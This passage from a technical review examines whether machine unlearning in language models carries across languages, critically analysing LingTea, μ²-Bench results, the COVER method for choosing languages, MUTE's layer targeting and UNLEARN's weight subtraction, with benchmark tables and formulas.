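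All six methods brought scores on the target facts below 0.10 in the source language, as intended. Scores in the other languages should have stayed near the taught model's 0.81, but they fell to between 0.10 and 0.18.

Whether unlearning removed the facts or damaged the language depended on the source language. With English as the source, it mostly removed the facts. NPO lowered the judge model's score for the target facts in the other nine languages from 0.846 to 0.107, while the score for neighbouring facts fell only from 0.790 to 0.741. With Arabic as the source, the ROUGE-L score for neighbouring facts after NPO was 0.596 in Arabic and 0.030 in the other languages. A score of 0.030 is low even for wrong answers, which suggests that the model was producing broken text or replying in Arabic.

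The failure of all six methods isn't surprising, because their training didn't reward the model for keeping the target facts in other languages. The training used only source-language examples, as in the common-goal test, which has the opposite aim. A fairer test would add the target facts in the other nine languages to the retain set. If the methods still failed, that would be better evidence that a model can't easily forget a fact in one language alone. Removing the part of the weights specific to one language may be more promising, since Lizzo and Heck found that doing so mainly affected that language.

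FAME can't show whether forgetting stays in one language or spreads to others. Each of its invented people exists in only one of five European languages, so it has no questions in German about an Italian actor, for example. Its published scores also pool all five languages.

Forgetting in only one language is also a debatable goal. Someone who wants a model to forget their home address doesn't want it to remain available in Spanish, and the problem is even clearer with hazardous knowledge. A model that passed the language-conditioned test perfectly would have the worst possible cross-lingual leakage by the usual standard of unlearning. Languages also don't correspond well to jurisdictions, since many countries share a language and many people speak several.

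Shao and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They chose the languages for legal, cultural, diplomatic and similar reasons, but warn that the choices aren't legal judgements. They describe the setting as a stress test of whether developers can control where forgetting spreads, and don't claim that passing it would mean the knowledge was gone. They also had no reference model for this setting. A model trained on the facts in nine languages might well answer in the tenth, so retraining wouldn't necessarily produce the behaviour the test checks for.

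Unlearning in only one language makes more sense in a few cases. A model may have learned an error in one language, perhaps from a bad translation, and a developer would want to remove it without changing the correct version in other languages. A new Japanese translation of an old novel may be under copyright when the original is not, although the developer would then have to remove the translator's wording, not the story. If the aim is only to stop a model from discussing a subject in one language, a filter that checks the language of the question and the answer could do that without changing the weights.

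## Does unlearning in several languages close the gap?

Unlearning in several languages narrows the gap but has not closed it. In models that had learned facts in six languages, 55% of answers still gave the facts in full after unlearning in English alone, compared with 20% after unlearning in the best three languages and 14% after unlearning in all six. Adding languages also made the models produce more gibberish. When a developer can cover only a few languages, the choice of languages matters a good deal, but even after unlearning in a well-chosen set of three, models kept between a quarter and almost half of their access to the unlearned information in the other languages.

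### LingTea, the first proposal

In 2024, Choi and colleagues unlearned text only in English in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and found that its recall of the same text in other languages hardly changed. They proposed adding parallel translations of every example to the forget set. To remove nearly all the false answers in their experiment, Lu and Koehn had to unlearn in both English and the language in which the model had learned them. They made a similar recommendation, as did Hwang and colleagues in 2025.

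A multilingual forget set needs a multilingual retain set. One common way to protect retained text is to keep the model's predictions close to those of the starting model, but this works badly in languages the starting model never learned well. For example, BLOOM's pretraining data contained 485 gigabytes of English and 0.24 gigabytes of Swahili, so copying its Swahili predictions would mostly preserve its mistakes.

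The method that Choi and colleagues devised, LingTea, alternates between two kinds of update. In the first, it draws a language at random and runs gradient ascent on forget examples in that language. In the second, it draws a language for the retain examples and minimises this loss, averaged over the tokens of each text:

$$\ell_r=\kappa\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0\,\Vert\,p_\theta\big)+(1-\kappa)\big(-\log p_\theta\big)$$

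The first term measures how far the model's probabilities for every possible next token have moved from those of the starting model, which acts as a teacher. The second is the ordinary training loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that comes next. The weight $\kappa$ is the teacher's average confidence in the text. If $\kappa$ is 0.7 for an English sentence and 0.2 for its Swahili translation, the model mainly copies the teacher in English and learns mainly from the sentence itself in Swahili.

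The formula contains no language label, so the weight differs between languages only because the teacher tends to be less confident in those it knows less well. The weight also applies only to retain examples, so no part of the method trains the model to forget in a language outside the forget set.

Choi and colleagues tested LingTea on two sizes each of BLOOM and another multilingual model, XGLM. One test used sentences from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, in English, five high-resource languages and four low-resource ones. The models had to forget 32 sentences in all ten languages. The score is the percentage of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. These are the results for the larger BLOOM model, which has three billion parameters:

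| Method | Forget sentences: English | High-resource | Low-resource | Other sentences: English | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 35.8 | 35.1 | 27.2 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Gradient difference | 25.5 | 24.1 | 15.0 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 25.2 |
| LingTea | 17.8 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 24.9 |
| LingTea, one language at a time | 13.8 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 26.9 |

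In English and the high-resource languages, LingTea lowered scores on the forget sentences more than gradient difference did, but it did not do so in the low-resource languages. The two methods did about the same damage to other sentences. Unlearning one language at a time lowered the forget scores further, but the work grows with the number of languages. LingTea takes about as long as unlearning in one language because it draws languages at random within a single run.

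The first row casts doubt on the whole test. Before unlearning, BLOOM predicted the forget sentences no better than the other sentences, so it had probably not memorised them. A model that had never trained on them would presumably also score about 36 in English, which would make the fall to 17.8 over-suppression. The model's perplexity on the English forget sentences rose from 42 to 21 million, which also suggests over-suppression. The result shows that LingTea can make chosen text improbable in ten languages at once without ruining the rest, but it is little evidence that LingTea can remove something the model had learned. The same doubt applies to the finding that English unlearning did not carry over, because making an English sentence harder to predict need not affect the wording of its French translation.

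A second test, more relevant to the question, used BMLAMA-53, a set of facts in fill-in-the-blank form, such as the country whose capital is Paris. Choi and colleagues trained the models to forget 32 of these facts in nine languages. The larger BLOOM model completed 50% of the English statements correctly before unlearning and 20% after LingTea. In five other high-resource languages, its score fell from 24% to 6%. Gradient difference lowered the English score slightly further, to 17%, but it also reduced accuracy on other English facts from 47% to 41%, which LingTea left unchanged. With the smallest XGLM model, LingTea lowered the English score only from 28% to 25%.

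Larger forget sets were harder to unlearn. When Choi and colleagues quadrupled the number of FLORES sentences, the score on those sentences stopped falling, and unlearning them in batches didn't help. They point out that with ten languages, a fourfold increase becomes a fortyfold one. They also included every language they tested in the forget set, so they could not show whether LingTea removes anything from a language that a developer leaves out.

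### Ranking first with most of the answers intact

Hwang and colleagues tested whether unlearning in several languages closes the gap with μ²-Bench, released in September 2026. In each experiment, models learn and unlearn facts in four of the benchmark's 12 languages, and four others are held out for testing. In the first setting, the models learn the facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and the held-out languages are Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. In the second, they learn them in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, and the held-out languages are English, Latvian, Korean and Urdu. The models learn 20 facts about each of 200 invented people, then unlearn the facts about 2, 6 or 10 of them.

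LingTea beat gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO in 58 of 84 comparisons in the source languages and in 72 of 84 in the held-out languages. The 84 comparisons come from seven scores in each of 12 experiments, which covered two models, two settings and three sizes of forget set. Hwang and colleagues conclude that multilingual unlearning needs methods designed for it.

But a method can rank first just because the others did worse. Here are the results for Gemma3-12B in the first setting, with two people to forget. All figures are percentages:

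| Method | Answer probability, source languages | Correct answers, source languages | Answer probability, held-out languages | Correct answers, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 55.8 | 76.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 72.4 | 91.9 | 37.5 | 68.8 |
| Gradient difference | 75.3 | 94.4 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| NPO | 47.9 | 83.1 | 26.1 | 67.5 |
| LingTea | 45.3 | 91.9 | 25.9 | 73.1 |

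LingTea more than halved the answer probability in the four held-out languages and narrowly ranked first on that measure. But the number of correct answers in those languages fell only from 123 to 117 out of 160 (20 facts about each of two people, in each language). Guessing at random from the benchmark's lists of possible answers, such as jobs, animals and colours, would get about 10% right. The correct answers had become less probable, but most were still more probable than any alternative. The model also answered 92% of the questions correctly in the four languages used for unlearning, so there was little forgetting that could carry over to the held-out languages.

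This is the only one of the 12 experiments in which LingTea did not leave the fewest correct answers in held-out languages. But it had little effect in five of the six Gemma experiments, where 71 to 76% of answers in those languages were still correct, compared with 77 to 80% before unlearning.

It removed much more from Qwen2.5-7B. In the second setting, with two people to forget, correct answers in held-out languages fell from 27% to 4%, which is below chance and suggests over-suppression. In the first setting, with six people, they fell from 41% to 16%. The benchmark's privacy score, which should be zero when the unlearned model is as hard to probe as the reference model, moved from −60 to +75 in that run because the answers went from suspiciously probable to suspiciously improbable. Gradient difference removed far less, but its score of −55 was nearer to zero.

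The count of 72 is also less impressive than it looks. Four of the seven scores are versions of the Knowledge Separability Score, and they account for 43 of the first places. Of the three rival methods, only gradient difference had a retain term comparable to LingTea's, because gradient ascent and NPO trained on the forget set alone.

It is also doubtful that the language-dependent weight explains LingTea's success here. The taught models gave the answers in the teaching languages a probability of almost 1. If the teacher is equally confident in the retain answers, $\kappa$ is close to 1 in every language, and LingTea simply copies the teacher. Choi and colleagues had compared LingTea with a copying-only version, which damaged performance on other text far more, but μ²-Bench doesn't include that version.

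A simpler explanation is that LingTea protects retained facts well, which allows stronger unlearning. Hwang and colleagues matched the methods on retained knowledge, so LingTea could use up to nearly four times the learning rate of gradient difference. With Qwen in the first setting and six people to forget, LingTea lowered answer probability in the source languages to 17%, while gradient difference left it at 56%. That difference alone would probably cause more forgetting in the held-out languages.

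The experiments with two people to forget allow a fairer comparison, since in each of them a rival reached about the same answer probability in the source languages as LingTea did:

| Experiment | Closest rival | Rival: source → held-out | LingTea: source → held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, first setting | NPO | 48% → 26% | 45% → 26% |
| Gemma, second setting | NPO | 55% → 43% | 54% → 17% |
| Qwen, first setting | Gradient difference | 41% → 24% | 42% → about 18% |
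| Qwen, second setting | Gradient difference | 42% → 30% | 43% → 29% |

LingTea's advantage disappears in two of the four held-out languages and remains in the other two, though it is large in only one of them. LingTea may therefore help forgetting spread under some conditions, but nobody has identified those conditions.

### One language, three or all six

Skow and colleagues varied the number of source languages directly in their six-language experiment, in which three models (Aya, Qwen and Llama) and three sets of languages gave nine taught models. They unlearned with SimNPO in English only, in three of the languages or in all six, with their usual stopping rule. A judge model read the answers that the unlearned models wrote in the six languages:

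| Source languages | Answers disclosing the whole fact | Gibberish answers | Fall in answer probability on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 20% | 13% | 0.105 |
| All six | 14% | 17% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in three languages instead of one removed most of the leakage. Going from three to six reduced leakage by another six points but increased gibberish by four points. Unlearning in six languages harmed retained facts no more than unlearning in English alone, so by these measures, covering every language damages the model's text more than its knowledge.

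Even with all six languages in the forget set, one answer in seven disclosed the whole fact. The comparison doesn't include the reference model's rate, so some of those answers may be lucky guesses. The stopping rule also allows up to a tenth of the original access to remain in any source language. Because this run used every language in which the model had learned the facts, it can't show whether they would still leak in a seventh language.

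The figure for three languages makes unlearning look more effective than it would be in practice, because Skow and colleagues picked the best set for each model after seeing the results. A developer handling a new unlearning request can't do that. In a related experiment with the mixed-script set of languages, after unlearning in ordinary choices of three languages, 27 to 29% of answers still disclosed the whole fact, and about half disclosed at least part of it.

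They also measured what remained in the languages they left out. The next table gives residual access in those languages, averaged over the nine taught models. For each number of source languages, it compares the best possible choice, the average over all choices and the worst:

| Number of source languages | Best choice | Average choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
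| Two | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Three | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Each language added to the forget set removed about another quarter of the access to the facts in languages outside it. This is the best evidence that multilingual forget sets do more than suppress a fact one language at a time. The effect appeared even though the models had learned every fact directly in the held-out languages, where separate traces could have survived.

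The table comes from a single run of each choice of languages, so luck exaggerates the gap between best and worst. When Skow and colleagues repeated all the sets of three languages with five different orders of the training examples, the averages were 0.32 for the best set, 0.41 for a typical one and 0.53 for the worst. Some of the reduction may also be due to damage to the model, which produced much more gibberish after unlearning in three languages than in one.

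### Choosing languages with COVER

Six languages give 20 possible sets of three, but 27 would give 2,925, far too many to try for each deletion request. Skow and colleagues therefore devised COVER, which predicts how well a set will work before any unlearning. It needs only the taught model and some harmless examples with translations, which they take from the retain set.

COVER starts from the idea that forgetting should spread between two languages if the model represents the same content similarly in both. Similarity alone is a poor guide, because a model may represent all questions about authors alike. COVER therefore uses a margin, which is a question's similarity to its own translation minus its similarity to the closest other question in that language. To measure similarity, it compares the model's internal activity at the last token of each question across languages, averaging over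 the layers. For example, if an English question has a similarity of 0.80 to its Hindi translation and 0.65 to the closest other Hindi question, the margin is 0.15. A margin near zero would mean that the model hardly distinguishes the right translation from a different question.

The average margin over many questions gives one number for each pair of languages. Here are some invented values:

| Source language | English | Spanish | Hindi | Nepali |
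|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.28 | – | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Hindi | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 |
| Nepali | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |

Suppose a developer can use only two source languages. For each remaining language, COVER takes the larger of the two sources' margins, assuming that one good source is enough, and then averages these values. If the sources are English and Spanish, the larger margin is 0.15 for Hindi and 0.10 for Nepali, which gives a score of 0.125. If they are English and Hindi, the larger margin is 0.30 for Spanish (from English) and 0.25 for Nepali (from Hindi), which gives 0.275, the highest score of any pair. English and Spanish have the highest average margins individually, but as a pair they score lower than every other pair except Hindi and Nepali, because they mostly cover each other.

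This simple version is called fixed coverage. The full version of COVER learns from past experiments how to rank the sets. It describes each set by six numbers, including the average, minimum and spread of the best margins, so it can penalise a set that leaves one language badly covered. It then fits a weight to each number so that sets that did better in the past score higher. The past results were for 180 sets, each averaged over five runs, which makes 900 unlearning runs, though a developer would need to do them only once.

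In the main test, Skow and colleagues applied COVER to two new forget sets of 400 question-answer pairs each. The languages were English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, and COVER had to pick three. These are the values of residual access in the other three:

| Model and forget set | Average set of three | Best set from an earlier request | COVER | Reduction from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
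| Aya, A | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 27% |
| Aya, B | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 27% |
| Qwen, A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 13% |
| Qwen, B | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 13% |
| Llama, A | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 8% |
| Llama, B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 15% |

COVER beat the average choice of languages every time, by 7.8 to 27.3%. The smallest gain, with Llama, varied so much between runs that it may be due to chance. For Aya and Qwen, the learned ranking picked the same languages as fixed coverage, so the 900 runs made no difference for those models. For Llama, reusing the language set that had worked best on an earlier request did as well as COVER on one forget set and clearly better on the other.

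The learned ranking did help in another test, in which Qwen had to forget 173 groups of documents from the LUME benchmark. COVER picked English, Japanese and Russian, the best of the 20 sets in both runs. This set lowered residual access from 0.41 to 0.32, while fixed coverage and the best earlier set lowered it only to 0.39.

The choice of which languages to unlearn in matters more for some groups of languages than for others. Among the six that include Hausa and Nepali, the worst set of three left about twice as much access to the unlearned knowledge as the best, and the ranking of sets was similar whatever the order of the training examples (median correlations of 0.81 to 0.89). Among six languages in Latin script, the differences were smaller and the ranking was much less stable (0.20 to 0.45). A developer who only needs to cover languages like German, Indonesian and Vietnamese would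 gain less from choosing carefully.

### Why the best single languages can make a poor set

The three languages that most reduce leakage elsewhere when unlearned separately do not necessarily make the best combination. For Qwen, with the mixed-script languages, those three were English, Spanish and Chinese, and combining them gave the worst result of all 20 sets in a single-run comparison. Japanese was the worst single source for all three models, but each model's best set of three included it. Similarly, among the languages of the main COVER test, Nepali was Aya's worst single source but was part of its best set.

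One possible reason that unlearning in a second language adds little is that its effects overlap with those of the first. For example, if unlearning in either English or Spanish also removes a fact in Russian, but neither removes it in Japanese, then adding Spanish to English helps little. A language that is rarely affected by unlearning in others is worth including even if it helps no other language, because direct unlearning may be the only way to remove the fact from it.

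The comparison also favours such languages. Residual access is averaged over the languages left out of a set, so a set that includes Japanese is not tested on Japanese. Different sets are therefore tested on different languages, and part of the apparent advantage comes from removing a hard language from the average.

Tests on all six languages avoid this problem. Skow and colleagues had their judge read answers in all of them after unlearning with COVER's set, with the three best single languages and with a few other sets as controls:

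| Model | Controls | Three best single languages | COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 29% | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama | 29% | 32% | 26% |

The figures are the share of answers that disclosed the whole fact. COVER did better than the three best single languages for Aya and Llama. The two tied for Qwen, even though Qwen's three best single languages had done so poorly in the held-out test. For Llama, the three best single languages leaked more than the controls. Finding the three best languages took 18 trial runs per model and request and required translating the forget set into all six languages, which defeats the purpose of covering only three.

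COVER gained only a few points here, and about a quarter of answers still revealed the whole fact. Aya also produced gibberish in 4.4% of answers, compared with 1.5% for the controls.

Skow and colleagues weighted the source languages unequally in the forget loss, based on how similarly their training updates changed the model. With English, Arabic and Chinese as sources, this lowered Qwen's rate of full disclosure from 34% to 26% without increasing gibberish. With English, Arabic and Japanese, Llama's rate fell from 32% to 26%, but its gibberish tripled to 18%. The exact weights may not matter much, since swapping the Arabic and Japanese weights in Qwen raised disclosure only from 30% to 31%, still below the 34% for equal weights.

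### Human-translated news

COVER's results so far come from benchmarks built for unlearning. Skow and colleagues also tested it on natural text from LORELEI, a collection of news documents built for use in emergencies in regions whose languages have little language technology. They selected 100 documents available through human translation in eight languages: Chinese, English, Russian, Spanish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili.

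The gains were much smaller. When the test prompt began at the start of a document, COVER's choice left Aya with 6.1% less access in the held-out languages than the average choice did, and Qwen with 2.6% less. When the prompt began in the middle of a document, the reductions were 2.0% and 0.9%. Each figure is a mean over two runs.

For prompts from the start of a document, these percentages and the reductions in points imply that about 70% of Aya's access and 86% of Qwen's remained in the held-out languages after unlearning in the languages COVER chose. With the invented authors, the same method had left 27 to 43% in these two models. Forgetting may have spread so poorly for news stories because continuing one depends on its exact wording, which differs in every language, whereas a short answer about an author's genre leaves less room for variation. Skow and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

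With COVER, the text the models generated for documents they were supposed to keep was also less similar to the originals than with an average choice of languages. On a 100-point overlap score, the difference was 5.6 points for Aya and 1.8 points for Qwen.

Skow and colleagues present LORELEI as a test in low-resource settings, although six of its eight languages are high-resource by their own benchmark's classification and the other two, Swahili and Bengali, are in the middle tier. Nobody has yet shown that unlearning in a well-chosen set of source languages removes real documents from languages with very little training text.

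### What translation can and can't supply

Deletion requests rarely arrive in several languages, so a developer building a multilingual forget set would usually have to translate them. Twenty facts about one person become 120 examples in six languages and 3,480 in all 174 combinations of language and script that Skow and colleagues tested. Languages written in two scripts may need examples in both, since unlearning Hindi questions in one script left the answers accessible in the other.

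Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Skow and colleagues needed only 75 to 125 training updates to unlearn in all six languages, and translation programs can produce thousands of short examples quickly. Checking the translations is harder. For μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues repeated their back-translation checks on 5,000 question-answer pairs in each of 11 languages until every pair passed, and a developer could hardly do that for every unlearning request.

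Translation errors matter more in a forget set than in a test. Hwang and colleagues found that a translation program may translate the month of March as the act of marching, so they supplied a definition with each term. If such an error got into a forget set, the model would learn to suppress a wrong answer about someone's birthday while the right one stayed accessible. The unlearning run could still meet its target, because progress is measured on the same mistranslated answer.

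Such errors are most likely where they are hardest to find. Skow and colleagues chose their translation program, GPT-5.2-chat, from nine candidates. Across 40 languages, a judge model, GPT-5.4, preferred its output to that of NLLB-200, an open translation model for about 200 languages, 95% of the time. But a translation can be better than NLLB-200's and still be poor, and the judge came from the same company as the translation program. Their automatic checks ruled out only four languages for teaching. One check flagged a language only if its direct quality score was below 0.30. The median score was 0.77, and no language failed. The back-translation failures in 19 languages may be due as much to the program that translated the text back into English as to the original translation.

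No study here compares human and machine translations of the same forget set, so the effect of translation errors on unlearning is unknown. The researchers used commercial services such as Google's and OpenAI's to translate facts about invented people. A developer who did the same for a real privacy request would be sending another company the personal details that someone wants erased.

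## Can unlearning target what the languages share?

Two methods try to target what the languages share, and both extend forgetting to languages outside the forget set. MUTE changes only one layer, where the model represents different languages most similarly. With forget examples in three languages, it cut a Llama model's average score on chemistry questions in seven languages from 75% to 1%. UNLEARN subtracts part of the weights. After unlearning in English, the model passed TOFU's forgetting test in Spanish and Italian but not in Hindi written in its own script. Neither result proves that the knowledge is gone, because MUTE's scores are so far below chance that it probably disrupted how the model answers, and TOFU's test can miss small differences.

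### Finding the layer to change

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) proposed MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure) in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*. They start from the three-stage account of multilingual models. If the middle layers represent meaning in much the same way for every language, changing them should affect every language. To find suitable layers, they run translated questions through the model and calculate two scores for each layer.

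The first score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures alignment across languages. For language $j$, they put the layer's activity at the last token of each question into a matrix $H_j$, with one row per question. The product $K_j=H_jH_j^{T}$ then lists how similar each question is to every other question in that language. CKA compares these lists for two languages:

$$\text{CKA}(j,k)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K_j,K_k)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K_j,K_j)\;\text{HSIC}(K_k,K_k)}}$$

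HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how well two such lists agree after subtracting their averages. CKA is 1 if the questions relate to one another in the same way in both languages. The layer's alignment score is the average CKA over all pairs of languages.

CKA can be high even when a Hindi question and its English translation produce different activity. Rotating all the Hindi activity in the same way would leave CKA unchanged, even if it moved every Hindi question far from its translation.

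The second score, the Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), measures language specificity and does depend on where the activity lies. It is the average similarity between different questions in the same language, minus the average similarity between different questions in different languages. If these averages are 0.62 and 0.60, LRDS is 0.02. A value near zero means the layer hardly groups text by language. But LRDS does not compare a question with its own translation, so a layer that responded to all text alike would also score near zero.

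A layer qualifies if its alignment is at least the average over all layers and its LRDS is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest LRDS of any layer. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ separately for each model:

| Model | α | Layers that qualify | Layer chosen for RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 | 8–23 | 9 |
| BLOOM-7b1 | 4.4 | 5–22 | 5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.5 | 19–24 | 19 |

They recommend plotting the scores and choosing $\alpha$ so that the range ends before LRDS rises sharply, which leaves room for judgement. With $\alpha$ at 2.0 instead of 2.5, Llama's range would end at layer 17.

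The final choice of layer depends on the unlearning method. For RMU and SimNPO, they take the first qualifying layer at which alignment peaks, so that the disruption runs through all later layers. For SLUG, which makes a single large update to one layer, the rule is to take the deepest qualifying layer. In Llama that is layer 23, but they use layer 20.

MUTE then freezes the rest of the model and trains only the chosen layer, using forget and retain examples in the source languages. This is similar to the original RMU, which changes only three neighbouring layers that its users pick by trial and error.

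### What happens at different depths

Li and colleagues used high school chemistry as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on 203 chemistry questions and about 2,000 history and law questions from MMLU. They then applied unlearning to the chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, with history and law as the retain set. The fine-tuning covered every language they later tested, so the models had also learned the answers directly in the languages held out of unlearning.

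These are the percentages of correct answers from Llama-3.1 after RMU at different layers. The seven languages are the three source languages plus German, French, Hindi and Italian:

| Layer changed | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, all seven | History and law, English | History and law, German | History and law, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 75 | 84 | 58 | 59 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 63 | 1 | 22 |
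| 4 | 2 | 1 | 75 | 35 | 45 |
| 9 (chosen) | 2 | 1 | 77 | 49 | 55 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 79 | 56 | 57 |
| 30 | 86 | 74 | 84 | 58 | 59 |

A change at layer 2 removed the chemistry answers but also nearly everything the model should have kept in German. The Italian score fell from 62% to 0%. Li and colleagues conclude that early layers do basic processing that every language needs. The retain set protected this processing only in the source languages. A change at layer 30 removed nothing. The researchers argue that earlier layers have already retrieved the knowledge by then, so a change that late cannot remove it.

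The table supports their explanation of layer 2 better than their explanation of layer 30. Everything the model writes passes through layer 30, so if RMU had scrambled the activity there, the chemistry answers would have gotten worse wherever the model stored the knowledge. The update was probably too weak. Li and colleagues tuned their settings at the chosen layer and used them at every depth. They add that other settings also failed at deep layers, but give no figures. The failure also had little to do with crossing languages, since the model did not forget in English either. Dang and colleagues had already found RMU less effective at later layers.

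Forgetting also transferred to the held-out languages at every depth where it worked at all. In this experiment, the choice among layers 2 to 16 determined how much damage unlearning did but had almost no effect on whether forgetting transferred.

Li and colleagues then swapped the roles, unlearning in German, French and Italian and holding out English, Spanish and Portuguese. The chemistry scores again fell to 1 or 2% in the held-out languages, and the model kept 54% on history and law. The result does not depend on having English in the forget set.

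### Does the rule pick the right layer?

The next table shows chemistry scores followed by history and law scores, averaged over languages. Li and colleagues tested seven languages with Llama, 12 with Qwen and eight with BLOOM:

| Model and method | Before | Early layer | Chosen layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 75 / 59 | 1 / 22 (layer 2) | 1 / 55 (layer 9) | 74 / 59 (layer 30) |
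| Llama, SimNPO | 75 / 59 | 1 / 55 (layer 2) | 0 / 59 (layer 9) | 69 / 58 (layer 30) |
| Llama, SLUG | 75 / 59 | 0 / 0 (layer 3) | 35 / 31 (layer 20) | 75 / 60 (layer 30) |
| Qwen, RMU | 43 / 15 | 0 / 5 (layer 2) | 16 / 13 (layer 19) | 34 / 14 (layer 23) |
| BLOOM, RMU | 14 / 8 | 0 / 6 (layer 2) | 0 / 6 (layer 5) | 13 / 8 (layer 29) |

In Llama, SimNPO gave the best result, with no correct chemistry answers and no average loss in history and law. But it did about as well at early layers. At layer 3, which doesn't qualify under the rule, accuracy was 1% on chemistry and 60% on history and law. The collapse at shallow layers therefore depends on the unlearning method, not only on the model.

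At layer 20, SLUG roughly halved both the chemistry score and the history and law score, so it was barely selective.

Qwen is the clearest case against the rule. At the chosen layer 19, 11 to 26% of chemistry answers were still correct, depending on the language. At layer 12, outside the qualifying range, only 0 to 4% were correct, and the model still averaged 12% on history and law, compared with 13% at layer 19. Layer 23 is inside the qualifying range, even though Li and colleagues present it as the deep layer where unlearning fails.

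The BLOOM results are weak evidence either way. The fine-tuned model answered only 8% of the history and law questions, so its score had little room to fall, and changing layer 2 gave almost the same result as changing layer 5.

Li and colleagues also compared MUTE with gradient ascent on all layers, using the same three source languages. At a high learning rate, gradient ascent cut chemistry to 1% but also cut history and law to 20%. At a lower rate, it left history and law at 62% but chemistry at 56%. MUTE did clearly better than both, with chemistry at 1% and history and law at 55%. However, MUTE used RMU, which has a retain term, and this gradient ascent had none. The comparison changes both the training objective and the number of layers, so it can't show that restricting the update to one layer made the difference. Running RMU or SimNPO on all layers would have been a fairer test.

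### What does a score of 1% mean?

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knew no chemistry but always picked an option would get about 25% right. Scores near 1% therefore suggest that the unlearned model often gives no usable answer, rather than that it knows no chemistry.

Li and colleagues say only that their scoring follows the standard protocol and uses the model's final output. It can't simply compare the probabilities of the four answer letters, because Llama scored only 3 to 12% on chemistry before fine-tuning and BLOOM only 10 to 20% even afterward, below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring apparently gives no credit to many answers in the wrong form. If so, fine-tuning taught the models the expected form as well as the answers, and unlearning could undo either.

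A reference model would help to separate the two, but Li and colleagues did not train one. It would be a copy of Llama fine-tuned only on history and law, so it would have learned the form of the answers but not the chemistry. If it scored 25% by guessing, the residual access after MUTE would be (1 − 25) / (75 − 25), or about −0.5, which would be substantial over-suppression.

They did look for the knowledge inside Llama, using a probe called the logit lens. It takes the activity at some layer and applies the model's final prediction step to it, as if no further layers followed. This gives a probability for the correct answer before the model has finished processing the question. Here are the averages over the seven languages:

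| Llama-3.1 | Probability of the correct chemistry answer |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22% |
| Fine-tuned | 28% |
| After RMU at layer 2 | 1% |
| After RMU at layer 9 | 1% |
| After RMU at layer 30 | 28% |

In the probe, the fall to 1% seems to reflect mainly that the model no longer answers chemistry questions with a letter. Li and colleagues take it as confirmation that MUTE removed the knowledge instead of just suppressing the output. But the model in the first row, which had never seen these questions in fine-tuning, gave the right answer a probability of 22%, about what one would expect if it divided its probability evenly among four letters. Fine-tuning added only six points, and unlearning removed those six and nearly all of the original 22. If the first model is the reference, residual access is about −3.7.

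It is also doubtful that the probe measured an early enough stage. Li and colleagues say they probed layer 9 and the output layer, but they give only one figure for each language. Changing layer 16 lowered the English figure from 29% to 2%. That change can't affect activity at layer 9, so at least part of the figure must come from layer 16 or later, closer to the output than to the layer MUTE changed.

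Even if a well-placed probe found nothing, that would not prove the knowledge had been erased. The logit lens detects only information already in a form that the final prediction step can use. Xiang and colleagues recovered much of the knowledge that their models appeared to have lost.

The test probably makes forgetting look broader than it is. One reason is that if the answers are letters, they are the same in every language, so the held-out tests change only the language of the question. In Skow and colleagues' tests, much more of the unlearned knowledge was still accessible after RMU when the answer changed language too. MUTE has not been evaluated on this harder test.

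Second, the forget set covers one entire school subject, while the retain set covers history and law, so a model could pass by failing any question that looks scientific. The benchmark in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* showed heavy losses on facts closely related to the targets. The closest equivalent here would be physics or biology, which Li and colleagues did not test. They also used the same questions for fine-tuning, choosing the layer and testing, so the scores don't show whether the model would still answer a new chemistry question.

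### Subtracting part of the weights

UNLEARN works directly on the weights and doesn't choose layers by how much the languages share. In *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2024) first used it to remove whole skills, such as solving maths problems, from Llama 2, which they tested in English.

The first step finds a part of the weights associated with the forget material. The method trains one layer at a time on this material, starting from random weights and keeping the other layers fixed. Each new matrix $T$ is the product of two narrow matrices, so it can represent only a few directions (16 in the original experiments), which together form a subspace.

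The second step separates this subspace from material the model should keep. They repeat the training on related retained material, which gives directions $u_1, u_2,\ldots$ From each forget direction $v$, they then remove whatever lies along those directions:

$$v' = v-\sum_j \frac{v\cdot u_j}{u_j\cdot u_j}\,u_j$$

For example, if the forget direction is (3, 4) and the only retained direction is (1, 0), the overlap is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4). Rebuilding the matrix from the remaining directions gives $T'$.

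The last step subtracts the result from the model's weights $W$. In the version that Lizzo and Heck describe for the cross-lingual tests, this is

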